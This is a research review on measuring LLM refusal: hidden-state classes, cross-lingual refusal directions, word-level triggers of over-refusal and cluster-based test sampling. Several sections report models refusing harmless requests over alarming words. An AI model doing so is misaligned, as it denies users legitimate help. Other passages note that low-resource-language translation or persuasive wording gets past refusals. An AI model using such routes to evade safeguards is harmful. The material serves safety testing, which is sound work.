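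The two partitions are more useful together. Crossing them gives the four cells of the table, and within each cell, both what the model should do and what it does are uniform. The failures are the 160 harmful requests the model answered and the 60 harmless ones it refused. The four cells form Hamlet and Taylor's ideal partition, which a tester could draw only by already knowing where the model fails. The hidden states could provide the row labels, which someone would otherwise have to assign by reading the requests.

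### Harmfulness as a label: Latent Guard

The reliability of those labels depends on how often the model's internal representation of harmfulness is correct. Zhao and colleagues used this representation to build a classifier called Latent Guard, which labels a request by the cluster its hidden state belongs to at the end of the request. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to flag unsafe content. On harmful requests whose persuasive wording had got past Qwen2's refusal, they report that Latent Guard classified 75% correctly and Llama Guard 17.8%. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the tested model had wrongly refused.

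These are the hard cases, so 75% is impressive for a classifier that needs no separate guard model, but it is less reassuring for test labels. The model answered all of these requests, and a tester relying on Latent Guard would label a quarter of them harmless and count the answers as passes. These errors don't average out, because the labels come from the same model that is being tested, and that model is likely to answer a harmful request that it doesn't represent as harmful.

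According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. A single cluster for all harmful requests therefore averages over the categories in the tester's examples and may fit a new category badly. Separate clusters for categories such as fraud and weapons would be more reliable, though each needs its own labeled examples.

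Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful requests and found that the internal harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged. If this also holds for ordinary updates, a team could use harmfulness classes in regression testing, which checks whether a new version of a system has broken something that worked before. The team would keep the same classes across versions and compare the refusal rate within each. A lower rate in the harmful class would suggest that the update had weakened refusal rather than changed how the model represents harmfulness.

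### Refusal directions in other languages

If one refusal direction worked for every language, testers with prompts in many languages would save a lot of work. Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 languages, including Arabic, Korean and Yoruba, and tested models from several families. The English refusal direction controlled refusal in every language in which the models normally refuse. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. With a direction added, the models answered almost no harmful requests in most languages. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel.

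Languages can share a direction but still need different cutoffs. Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score to measure how well the harmful and harmless groups separate. For one prompt, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the other. A prompt at an average distance of 2 from its own group and 4 from the other scores 0.5, and one equally far from both scores 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Chinese and Thai. Because the groups are less separated in German, a cutoff that works in English may put part of a German group on the wrong side.

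Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, although the model reliably refuses harmful requests in German and mostly fails to refuse them in Yoruba. A tester therefore can't take well-separated clusters as a sign that the model will refuse harmful requests.

The harmful requests that the models answered usually lay between the two groups. A tester with a limited budget should take extra prompts from this region, just as the tester of the ticket site would try the ages on either side of 16.

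All these readings come from the template tokens, and Wang and colleagues call their analysis "downstream" of the point where the model recognizes harm. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) studied 18 languages and found that when the model failed to refuse, harmfulness could often still be read from its hidden states. So translating a request can also move it out of the refused group while leaving it in the harmful group.

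Yoruba was the only language in the first study with very few digital resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The model refused about 75% of harmful requests in Belarusian, but only 12% in Bashkir and 8% in Tajik. Removing a direction can't lower the refusal rate much in Bashkir and Tajik because it is already so low. Ivanova therefore measured each effect as a share of the model's original refusals. If the model refuses 12 of 100 requests before the intervention and 6 after, the effect is 0.5.

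By this measure, the English direction had an effect of at least 0.8 in all four languages. The Belarusian direction had an effect above 0.9 in English and Belarusian, but only about 0.56 in Tajik and 0.13 in Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no useful effect in those two languages, and removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more often in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions from such languages don't reliably control refusal anywhere. The study's compliance rates imply that the Tajik direction did have some effect in other languages, about 0.6 in Belarusian and 0.3 in English, so it is better described as unreliable than inert.

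The failure makes sense because researchers compute these directions from the difference between the mean hidden states of harmful and harmless requests. When a model answers nearly everything in a language, both kinds of request lead to the same outcome, so that difference contains little about refusal. The groups also hardly separate, with silhouette scores falling from 0.36 for English to 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir.

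Some of the signal may be at different layers. Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was at right angles to it. The Bashkir direction resembled the English one most around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did so around layers 20 to 25. These results come from one model and machine-translated prompts, and Ivanova was least confident when checking the Bashkir translations.

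Adding the English direction raised the refusal rate from 76% to 99% in Belarusian, but only to 59% in Bashkir and 57% in Tajik. Even a direction that works in a language may act on only some prompts in that language. For languages in which a model refuses reliably, a tester can use one direction and set a separate cutoff for each language. For Bashkir or Tajik, the tester would have to generate the answers and read them.

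## How far wording alone changes refusal

Wording can change whether a model refuses a request, so a tester cannot put every wording of it in one class and try just one. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on harmful and harmless requests, each with and without alarming words. The model refused every harmful request in both versions, but alarming words raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 8% to as much as 59%. Wording cannot raise a refusal rate that is already 100%, so experiments on wording need requests that a model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses.

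### Harmless requests that models refuse

Many of these requests come from benchmarks of over-refusal. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts that sound dangerous, including the question about killing a Python process. OR-Bench has 80,000 such prompts in 10 categories. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), XSTest identified "lexical overfitting", in which models react to particular words and not to what the sentence asks, as a primary cause of false refusals. Text meant to reduce refusals can also increase them, as it did for the small models in the legal study when the prompt invoked legal authority.

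Recent models answer most prompts in the older over-refusal benchmarks, which leaves few refusals to measure. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this for six models, tested on prompts from ten public collections. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, found large changes between model generations. They told 16 open-weight models to adopt a persona and then classify texts, with the instructions phrased in nine ways. When asked to rate how offensive a text is, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Personas and phrasing mattered less in newer models, but the trend wasn't uniform. Gemma 7B refused 0.2% of these ratings, and the newer Gemma 2 9B refused 13%.

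Wording can affect refusal even without an alarming word. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked for recommendations of local services in several paraphrases. The version that asked for a list never got a refusal. For doctors and nursing homes, two versions framed around advice and trust got refusals 64% to 84% of the time. These may not be true paraphrases, since listing doctors commits the model to less than saying which one to trust. Most experiments on wording face this problem, because changing the words can easily change the request slightly.

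### Adding and replacing one word

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, kept changes to the wording as small as possible. They tested eight open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters and sampled ten answers to each prompt so they could compare refusal rates instead of single outcomes.

One experiment added an unrelated harm word to 130 harmful requests that all eight models had answered at least some of the time. The table gives each model's original refusal rate and the rise in percentage points when the word was at the start, in the middle or at the end.

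| Model | Original refusal rate | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10% | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22% | 21 | 12 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22% | 37 | 21 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17% | 34 | 21 | 46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22% | 37 | 21 | 49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3% | 10 | 8 | 29 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 4% | 9 | 7 | 18 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4% | 7 | 4 | 11 |

Adding a word to the end of a prompt raised refusal in every model, by 10 to 49 points. In a separate chat, Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-4B to name the word that someone had inserted by accident. Even on the prompts where it reliably identified the word, the insertion raised refusal by 19 to 33 points, depending on the word's position.

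In another test, the change in wording may also have changed how the model interpreted the request. Zhang and colleagues added one of ten words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, to harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Refusal was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words, and 99% of the refusals treated the added word as part of the request. If the model takes a slur at the end of a question as something the user wants to discuss, it is misreading the question rather than simply reacting to a keyword.

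Replacing a word avoids this difficulty, because the prompt remains an ordinary sentence. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that a model had refused, all from the hard part of OR-Bench, and replaced one content word in each with a synonym that had no harmful associations. This lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusal by at most 2 points.

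The synonyms weren't always exact. No human checked them, but Zhang and colleagues asked two other language models whether each edited prompt still made the same request. GPT-6 Luna accepted 61% of these replacements and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 79%, although both accepted more than 80% when the replaced words were unimportant. Among the prompts that both models accepted, the replacement lowered refusal by 2 to 16 points. A change in meaning may therefore explain much of the largest effects, but wording has some effect of its own.

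### Isolating the shift that harm words share

Adding "bomb" to the end of a prompt changes the model's hidden states because the prompt gets longer, it ends in a noun that doesn't fit, and the noun has its own meaning. To isolate the part of the change related to harm, Zhang and colleagues paired each harm word with a neutral word of matching length, such as "bomb" with "garden" and "illegal" with "compass". They made two versions of the same prompt, one with each word, and subtracted one hidden state from the other, which cancels whatever the two versions share. They read the hidden states just before the reply, where prompts tend to group by whether the model refuses them.

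They did this for every combination of 96 prompts and 24 word pairs, and split each difference into four parts:

D_pw = μ + A_p + B_w + I_pw.

Here μ is the average over all combinations, A_p is the part specific to prompt p, B_w is the part specific to word pair w, and I_pw is the remainder. Suppose there are two prompts and two word pairs, and each hidden state is a single number.

| | bomb − garden | illegal − compass | Average |
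|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The shared shift μ is 4. Prompt 1 adds 2 and prompt 2 subtracts 2, while the first word pair subtracts 1 and the second adds 1. These parts reproduce all four numbers (for example, 5 = 4 + 2 − 1), so the remainder is zero. If harm words had nothing in common, their differences would point in unrelated directions and largely cancel in the average.

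At one of the two positions that Zhang and colleagues read in Qwen3.5-4B, the shared shift accounted for 30% of the squared length of the differences, the words' own effects for 15%, the prompts' effects for 32% and the remainder for 23%. For 21 of the 24 harm words, the average difference had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 with the shared shift. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effect on refusal.

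To test whether the shift predicts refusal, Zhang and colleagues computed it from one set of prompts and words and applied it to another. On the new combinations, the harm word moved the hidden state in the expected direction 95% of the time. They then removed the average effect of each prompt and each word, and compared the size of the movement with the change in refusal. The rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the two orderings match and 0 means they are unrelated. At the added word's own token, the correlation was only about 0.2, because the hidden state there mostly reflects which word it is.

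Each of the other models had its own shared shift. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between how far an added word moved along the shift and how much refusal rose ranged from 0.32 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 0.77 in Qwen3.5-9B. In every model, the shift predicted the rise in refusal better than at least 997 of 1,000 random directions. The prediction is still weak in some models, and at a correlation of 0.32 a tester would often rank two prompts in the wrong order.

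The shift also affects refusal directly. Adding it to the hidden states of unmodified requests, at 1.5 times its average size, raised refusal by 4 to 39 points, while random directions of the same size changed it by at most 2 points.

Zhang and colleagues scored 71,583 words in Qwen3.5-4B by adding each one to harmless prompts and measuring how far it moved the hidden state along this direction. The scores depended heavily on the prompts. "Bomb" ranked above 97% of the words when added to harmless prompts that the model refuses, but above only 70% when added to harmless prompts that it answers. Some words that scored high on the answered prompts, such as "proteins" and "phytoplankton", didn't change refusal at all. The rankings also differed between models, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.81. A tester therefore can't use one list of dangerous words to divide prompts for every model.

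### Refusal triggers from safety training

Over-refusal may begin in safety training, when developers show a model harmful requests paired with refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out that a harmful request also contains harmless material. If someone asks for help making a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers, the harmful part is the deception, but the model also learns to associate refusal with making a video, endorsing a product and the phrase "Can you help me". Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

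Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from training requests and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. GPT-4o then rewrote the harmless version to be less and less like the original. The researchers took a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refused anything, trained it on both refusals and ordinary helpful answers, and compared its refusal rates.

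| Request | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| harmless version of a training request | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| same content in different words | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| one detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| free to drop any details | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Rewording a request without changing its content changed the refusal rate by less than 1 point. Refusal fell only as the request lost the people, objects and actions it shared with the training example. Llama 2, which was trained somewhat differently, showed the same pattern. So a paraphrase can keep these harmless triggers intact, and a tester who groups requests by content might correctly put all the refused wordings together.

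Xue and colleagues also looked for the triggers in hidden states. They trained Llama 2 only on refusals, then gave it harmless requests from Koala, a collection of ordinary conversations. For each request, they found the most similar triggers by comparing hidden states at the last token, averaged over layers 15 and up. The requests the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered were.

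This is consistent with closeness to a trigger causing the refusal, but doesn't establish it. Hidden states near the end of a prompt can reflect whether the model is about to refuse, and the trained model refused about 95% of the triggers. A refused request could therefore be close to a trigger just because the model refuses both.

The training results are stronger evidence. When the harmless part of the training data was about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, the trained Llama 3 model refused 96% of grade-school math problems. Replacing those examples with 248 harmless ones built from the triggers lowered that to 1%. The model's refusal rate on the hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 99.9% to 59%. On one benchmark, however, the share of harmful requests that it didn't refuse rose from 1.4% to 8%.

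The form of the refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses safe prompts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal into a stock opening, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They trained models on the same 256 harmful requests, paired with either part or both. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on both parts and 71% after training on explanations alone. The model trained on explanations alone still refused 98% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, but in another the share it answered rose from 2% to 6%.

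A model trained on explanations that all began with "Thank you for asking!" also answered only 44% of the safe prompts, so the wording of the apology isn't the whole cause. Kim and Kim argue that a fixed opening encourages a model to rely on superficial cues. On 48 of the 79 XSTest prompts they examined, the model trained on both the apology and the explanation relied mainly on a risky word. The model trained on explanations alone did so on none of them.

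They then tried to attach refusal to each of five words. They trained a separate model for each word, adding the stock opening only to the roughly 51 responses whose request contained that word. For each word, the table gives the share of 50 harmless questions that each model answered.

| Word in the question | No stock opening | Opening tied to this word | Opening tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
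| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

Every word had its lowest rate when the opening was tied to it, which supports the idea that a model can learn to refuse in response to a keyword. But the drop for "kill" is only 3 questions out of 50, and most of the drop for "money" also occurred when the opening was tied to a different word. "Steal" and "shoot" give clearer evidence.

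Newer models may have less of this problem. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models gave more varied refusals and explained them more often.

### Predicting refusal and ignoring paraphrase

Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that, across 647 requests, both the model's internal representation of harm and its refusals changed with the wording even though the intent stayed the same. This is a failure for a tester who wants hidden states to group requests purely by intent, but it may be useful for finding out which prompts the model refuses.

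A hidden state, or the class it falls in, is invariant to paraphrase if it stays the same when only the wording changes. A class predicts refusal if all the prompts in it get the same outcome. A class can have both properties when the model answers every wording of a request, but if the model refuses some wordings and answers others, a class that ignores wording must include both refused and answered prompts.

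Suppose a model never refuses one wording of a request and refuses another 70% of the time. If equal numbers of prompts use each wording, a single class containing both has a refusal rate of 35% and a within-class disagreement of 2 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.46. With a separate class for each wording, the disagreement is 0 in one and 0.42 in the other, an average of 0.21. The remaining disagreement comes from sampling. The separate classes are better for testing because they distinguish prompts that have the same meaning but different refusal rates.

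The replacement experiments suggest that hidden states can show where to split an equivalence class. In a second version, Zhang and colleagues used each model's word scores to choose both the word to replace in a harmless prompt and its synonym. The difference between the two words' scores hardly predicted how much refusal would fall, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.16. The shift in the prompt's hidden state predicted the fall better, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.80. A tester therefore learns more by running each paraphrase through the model than by looking up the scores of its words.

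Context matters as well as individual words. Zhang and colleagues looked for the word that moved each XSTest prompt furthest toward refusal, and "kill" was the top word in both the safe and the unsafe prompts. Grouping prompts by keyword would therefore have put many safe and unsafe prompts in the same class. But when whole prompts were compared along the same direction, a randomly chosen unsafe prompt lay further toward refusal than a randomly chosen safe one at least 94% of the time in every model.

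However, hidden states also separate paraphrases for reasons unrelated to refusal. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared three forms of prompt in 108 matched sets. The forms were separable at layer 1, but refusal became highly predictable only much later. Between layers 50 and 55, a refused prompt scored above an answered one more than 99% of the time. Classes based on layer 1 would have split the sets by form but been of little use for predicting refusal.

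Middle layers can have the opposite problem and group prompts that get different outcomes. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as classifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" At layer 12, the hidden states formed clusters by task, with a silhouette score of 0.45. Within a task, refused and answered prompts separated much less clearly, with a peak score of 0.17 in a later layer. K-means at layer 12 would probably put refused and answered translation requests in the same class. The study had only 48 refused harmless prompts, all from two tasks, but task clusters were similarly strong in two other models.

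Inconsistency scores can also conflate the two properties. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built about 10,000 prompts by paraphrasing 2,000 borderline but harmless ones. They compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts the model had answered, using differences in token vectors, next-token probabilities and how predictable the text was to the model. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. By this measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals were severely inconsistent with their neighbors, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

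Anonto and colleagues conclude from Qwen's low score that it refuses more consistently than Mistral. But the score rises when a model processes a refused prompt differently from similar prompts that it answered, so Qwen's low score could also mean that it processed the prompts it refused almost like the ones it answered. If so, Qwen's refusals might be harder to isolate with internal classes than Mistral's.

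A tester could use the distinction by writing ten paraphrases of a harmless request and projecting their hidden states onto the shift that harm words share. If only two paraphrases can be fully tested, the natural choice is the ones with the highest and lowest projections. If the model answers one and refuses the other, the set needs more than one class. Some splits will be unnecessary, as they would be for "phytoplankton", and each adds an extra test. Merging paraphrases that the model treats differently is worse, because it can hide a refusal.

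## Choosing and counting tests with clusters of hidden states

Classes that mix passes and failures can still save a tester work. To estimate a model's overall pass rate, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly, the tester mainly needs classes whose pass rates differ from one another. Researchers have used clusters of hidden states to choose tests for such estimates, and to judge existing test suites by counting how many clusters each suite reaches.

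### How classes make an estimate more precise

Suppose a large pool of prompts divides into two classes of equal size, and the model passes 95% of the prompts in one class and 15% in the other. Its overall pass rate is 55%. If the tester draws n prompts at random from the whole pool, the variance of the estimated pass rate is

0.55 × 0.45 / n = 0.2475/n.

Some of this variance comes from luck in how many prompts each class contributes. A sample of 100 might contain 58 prompts from the easy class, which would push the estimate up to about 61%. Proportional sampling removes this source of error by taking exactly n/2 prompts from each class. The variance is then Σ w_k p_k(1 − p_k) / n, or half the within-class disagreement divided by n. In the example, it is

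(0.5 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.85) / n = 0.0875/n.

With 100 tests, the typical error falls from about 5 percentage points to 3. Random sampling would need 283 tests to do as well.

If the two classes pass at 60% and 50%, the overall rate is again 55%, but proportional sampling lowers the variance only from 0.2475/n to 0.245/n. When every class has the same pass rate, it doesn't lower the variance, as *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) points out. Two clusters can therefore be far apart in hidden-state space without helping to reduce the variance.

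The tester can also take more prompts from classes whose results vary more. The best split gives each class a number of tests proportional to its size times its standard deviation. In the earlier example, the class that passes at 95% would get 38% of the tests and the class at 15% would get 62%, which lowers the variance only slightly further, to 0.0827/n. The gain is larger when all prompts in one class give the same result. If the classes pass at 100% and 50%, sending every test to the second class halves the variance compared with proportional sampling, but the tester would have to know in advance that the first class never fails.

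Grouping prompts by predicted result may work better than grouping them by hidden states. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports that, with proportional sampling, the choice of classes affects the error only through how much predicted performance varies within them. A tester who can predict well whether the model will pass each prompt therefore needs only those predictions to form the classes. In the paper's experiments, k-means on predicted performance gave more precise estimates than k-means on feature representations from the same model. Clusters of hidden states make most sense when the tester has no good predictions.

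### Clusters by task

Hidden states might still help if they group prompts by task, since a model that does well at trivia may do badly at algebra. Wu and Varshney (2025), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, looked for such groups in a six-layer model they trained on 50 artificial tasks. Each task paired input symbols with output symbols and had about 152 versions of its instruction that differed in vocabulary and structure. Many tasks shared the same inputs, so the model had to identify the task from the instruction.

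The researchers ran k-means on the hidden states at the last token before the answer. By the end of training, the clusters closely matched the tasks, even for instructions the model hadn't been trained on. The match improved gradually during training and was generally better in higher layers. Some instructions differed by only one word but belonged to different tasks, as "return the initial letter" and "return the secondary letter" would in English. These mostly fell in separate clusters, so the clusters didn't simply reflect similar wording.

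The scores may be somewhat inflated, because Wu and Varshney first processed the hidden states with t-SNE, a method that can make groups look more distinct, wherever this improved the clustering. The tasks are also far simpler than real prompts. Even perfect task clusters would mix the algebra problems a model solves with those it gets wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, prompts clustered by task, but refused and answered prompts for the same task stayed mixed. Task clusters can improve an estimate when pass rates differ between tasks, but one test still can't represent the rest of its cluster.

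### How AcTracer chooses tests

*Active Testing of Large Language Model via Multi-Stage Sampling* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces AcTracer, a tool for testers who have a pool of prompts but can grade only some of the answers. The tool relies on the assumption that prompts in the same cluster of hidden states get similar results.

AcTracer records each prompt's hidden state at a middle layer, such as layer 16 of 32, just before the model produces its first output token. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, then reduces each hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 64. Keeping 128 numbers instead made the estimates slightly worse.

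The tool then groups the vectors with balanced k-means, which puts the same number of prompts in every cluster. Huang and colleagues chose it because ordinary k-means sometimes produces extremely uneven clusters, which made the estimates worse. But natural classes are rarely the same size. Suppose a pool contains 90 programming questions, which the model passes 95% of the time, and 10 harmful requests, which it passes 15% of the time. Two balanced clusters must have 50 prompts each, so even the best split puts the 10 harmful requests in a cluster with 40 programming questions.

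| Partition | Variance with n tests |
|---|---|
| none (random sampling) | 0.113/n |
| two balanced clusters of 50 | 0.107/n |
| the natural classes of 90 and 10 | 0.056/n |

The balanced clusters lose almost all of the benefit. Ten clusters of 10 could recover it by putting the harmful requests in their own cluster, so the benefit depends heavily on the number of clusters.

To choose the number of clusters, AcTracer computes the inertia, the sum of squared distances from each vector to its cluster's center. Inertia always falls as the number of clusters grows, so the tool looks for the elbow, the point after which more clusters reduce it much less. It also limits the number of clusters so that the budget allows about four tests for each. This method doesn't use graded answers, so the elbow may not give the number that best separates passes from failures.

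AcTracer begins by testing two prompts from each cluster. It then repeatedly takes the next prompt from the cluster with the highest value of

B_k = (w_k / T_k)(s_k + 2β / √T_k),

where w_k is the cluster's size, T_k is the number of tests it has had so far, s_k is the standard deviation of their results, and β is a constant that depends on the budget. The rule favors clusters with varied results, and the second term makes up for the fact that a standard deviation from a few tests is unreliable. That term is very large, however. With a budget of 100 tests, β is about 4.6, so after 10 tests in a cluster the term is about 2.9, while the standard deviation of pass-or-fail results can't exceed about 0.5. For equal-sized clusters, the rule will therefore spread a small budget almost evenly.

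Within the chosen cluster, AcTracer picks the prompt that brings the distribution of the model's confidence among the tested prompts closest to that of the whole cluster. It computes confidence from the probabilities of the output tokens. If half of a cluster's prompts have a confidence of 0.2 and half have 0.8, and AcTracer has tested one at 0.2, it will next test one at 0.8. Finally, it estimates the overall pass rate by averaging the clusters' pass rates, weighted by cluster size. Matching confidence can make a small sample more representative, but unlike random sampling, it doesn't guarantee that the estimate will be right on average.

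Calculating confidence also limits how much work the method saves. For ordinary questions, AcTracer averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, so the model must answer every prompt in the pool, and only the amount of grading is reduced. For exam questions, mathematics and code, it uses just the first token. Clustering time grows at most with the cube of the pool's size, which Huang and colleagues consider manageable for benchmarks of 100 to 10,000 prompts.

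### How well it works

The original experiments tested Llama 2 7B on questions, exams and mathematics, and Code Llama 7B on programming. For each dataset, the researchers graded between 5% and 50% of the prompts and compared the estimated score with the score on the full dataset. They repeated each run ten times and summarized the results as the area under a curve of relative error. AcTracer had the smallest area in seven of the eight settings. On AGIEval, a collection of exams, the areas correspond to an average relative error of about 2.2%, against 3.6% for random sampling. The model answered 23% of the AGIEval questions correctly, so AcTracer's estimate was typically off by 0.5 percentage points, and random sampling's by 0.8.

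An expanded 2025 version of the study added Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4. AcTracer was the best method in 26 of 32 combinations of model and dataset, which is strong evidence that the complete method beats the five alternatives.

Those alternatives included random sampling and a method that groups prompts by the model's confidence. Two others, CES and PACE, use hidden states from the last layer to choose prompts that represent the whole pool. In the original experiments, CES and PACE each did worse than random sampling in six of the eight settings, so using hidden states does not guarantee a better estimate.

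The choice of layer also matters. Replacing the middle layer with the last one made AcTracer's results 21.72% worse on average in the expanded study, which fits the evidence that similarity of meaning peaks in the middle layers. The effect varied in the original experiments. Using the last layer nearly doubled the error on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, but reduced it by about 11% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

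The original study's one exception was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions and scores the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. AcTracer estimated informativeness best but came second to PACE for truthfulness, with an average relative error of 3.8% against PACE's 2.3%. TruthfulQA produced exceptions in the expanded study too. Huang and colleagues suggest that truthfulness differs from ability, and that PCA discards the information about truthfulness.

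### What the clusters contribute

To see which parts of AcTracer matter, the researchers removed them one at a time. Splitting the budget in proportion to cluster size, instead of adaptively, changed the error by only a few percent in either direction. This is probably because the large second term in the adaptive rule makes AcTracer split a small budget almost evenly.

The other two changes had larger effects. The table gives the average relative error for the original experiments, which is each reported area divided by the range of budgets.

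| Dataset | Random sampling | Clusters, random choice within them | Eight clusters, confidence matching | Full AcTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| TriviaQA | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| NQ-open | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| GSM8K | 8.4% | 9.3% | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| TruthfulQA, informative | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 4.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
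| MBPP (programming) | 7.1% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| HumanEval | 14.1% | 13.0% | 20.8% | 8.0% |

When AcTracer chose tests at random within clusters, its error averaged only about 4% lower across the eight settings than that of random sampling from the whole pool. The full method's error averaged 26% lower. If pass rates had differed strongly between clusters, as in the example with 95% and 15%, the clusters alone would have reduced the error much more. The clusters therefore seem to have been only weakly related to whether the model passed.

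With confidence matching but a fixed eight clusters instead of the searched number, the method again did about as well as random sampling on most datasets, and much worse on HumanEval. The HumanEval result may come partly from the test design, because eight clusters need at least 16 tests and 5% of HumanEval is only 8 problems. On TriviaQA, the largest dataset, eight clusters did slightly better than the searched number.

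AcTracer's advantage thus depends on matching confidence within a suitable number of clusters. This could be because the same confidence means different things for different kinds of prompts, as Huang and colleagues argue, so matching works better among similar prompts. But matching confidence within small groups might also help when the groups have nothing to do with hidden states. Running AcTracer with random groups of the same size would settle this, but the study doesn't include such a run.

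The researchers also did not replace the hidden states with embeddings of the prompt text while keeping the rest of the method. The closest comparison is DiffuseSampling, which clusters embeddings of the model's answers. It had a higher error than AcTracer in all eight settings, and on AGIEval its error was more than five times as high. But DiffuseSampling also chooses prompts from its clusters differently, and its creators designed it for choosing between models. The comparison therefore shows that AcTracer estimates scores better, but not that hidden states make better clusters than text.

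### Choosing tests without clusters

A tester can also choose prompts without clusters, by how likely the model is to get them wrong. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model, the surrogate, to predict the correct answers, with a few labeled examples in its prompt and no further training. The method samples an input more often if the surrogate's predictions suggest that the tested model will do badly on it. It then reweights the results to avoid bias, so an input that was twice as likely to be chosen as it would have been at random counts roughly half as much.

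On four text classification tasks, this reduced the error by 32% on average compared with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing Llama 2 70B, and the tester could choose the inputs without running the larger model on the whole pool. The method did poorly for one version of Llama 2 70B on a dataset of movie reviews, which Berrada and colleagues traced to incorrect labels in the dataset.

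The 32% isn't directly comparable with AcTracer's results, since the two studies use different tasks and error measures. But a surrogate doesn't need access to the tested model's hidden states, so testers could also use one for a commercial chatbot. Clustering does need that access, so it has to offer some other benefit to justify it. It might show what a test suite has missed, which a single estimated pass rate can't do.

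### From neuron coverage to cluster coverage

Conventional software testers often measure coverage, such as the share of a program's code that their tests run. Neuron coverage, proposed in 2017 with a tool called DeepXplore, is an equivalent for neural networks. It is the percentage of neurons that at least one test activates. DeepGauge, a later set of criteria, divides each neuron's range of values into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Critics soon found that high coverage was easy to achieve and was a weak indicator of quality. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated almost every neuron, and notes that testers could still find unusual behavior after coverage had reached 100%. The title of *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding, and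 *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of how many faults a set of tests will detect.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) tried to improve the measure with a criterion that considers all the neurons in a layer together, and found that it correlated substantially with a test suite's ability to reveal faults. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) compared tests that aim for coverage with tests that use the network's gradients to find errors directly. Aiming for coverage was less effective, but retraining on the gradient-based tests did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found, so coverage may lead to different faults from other methods.

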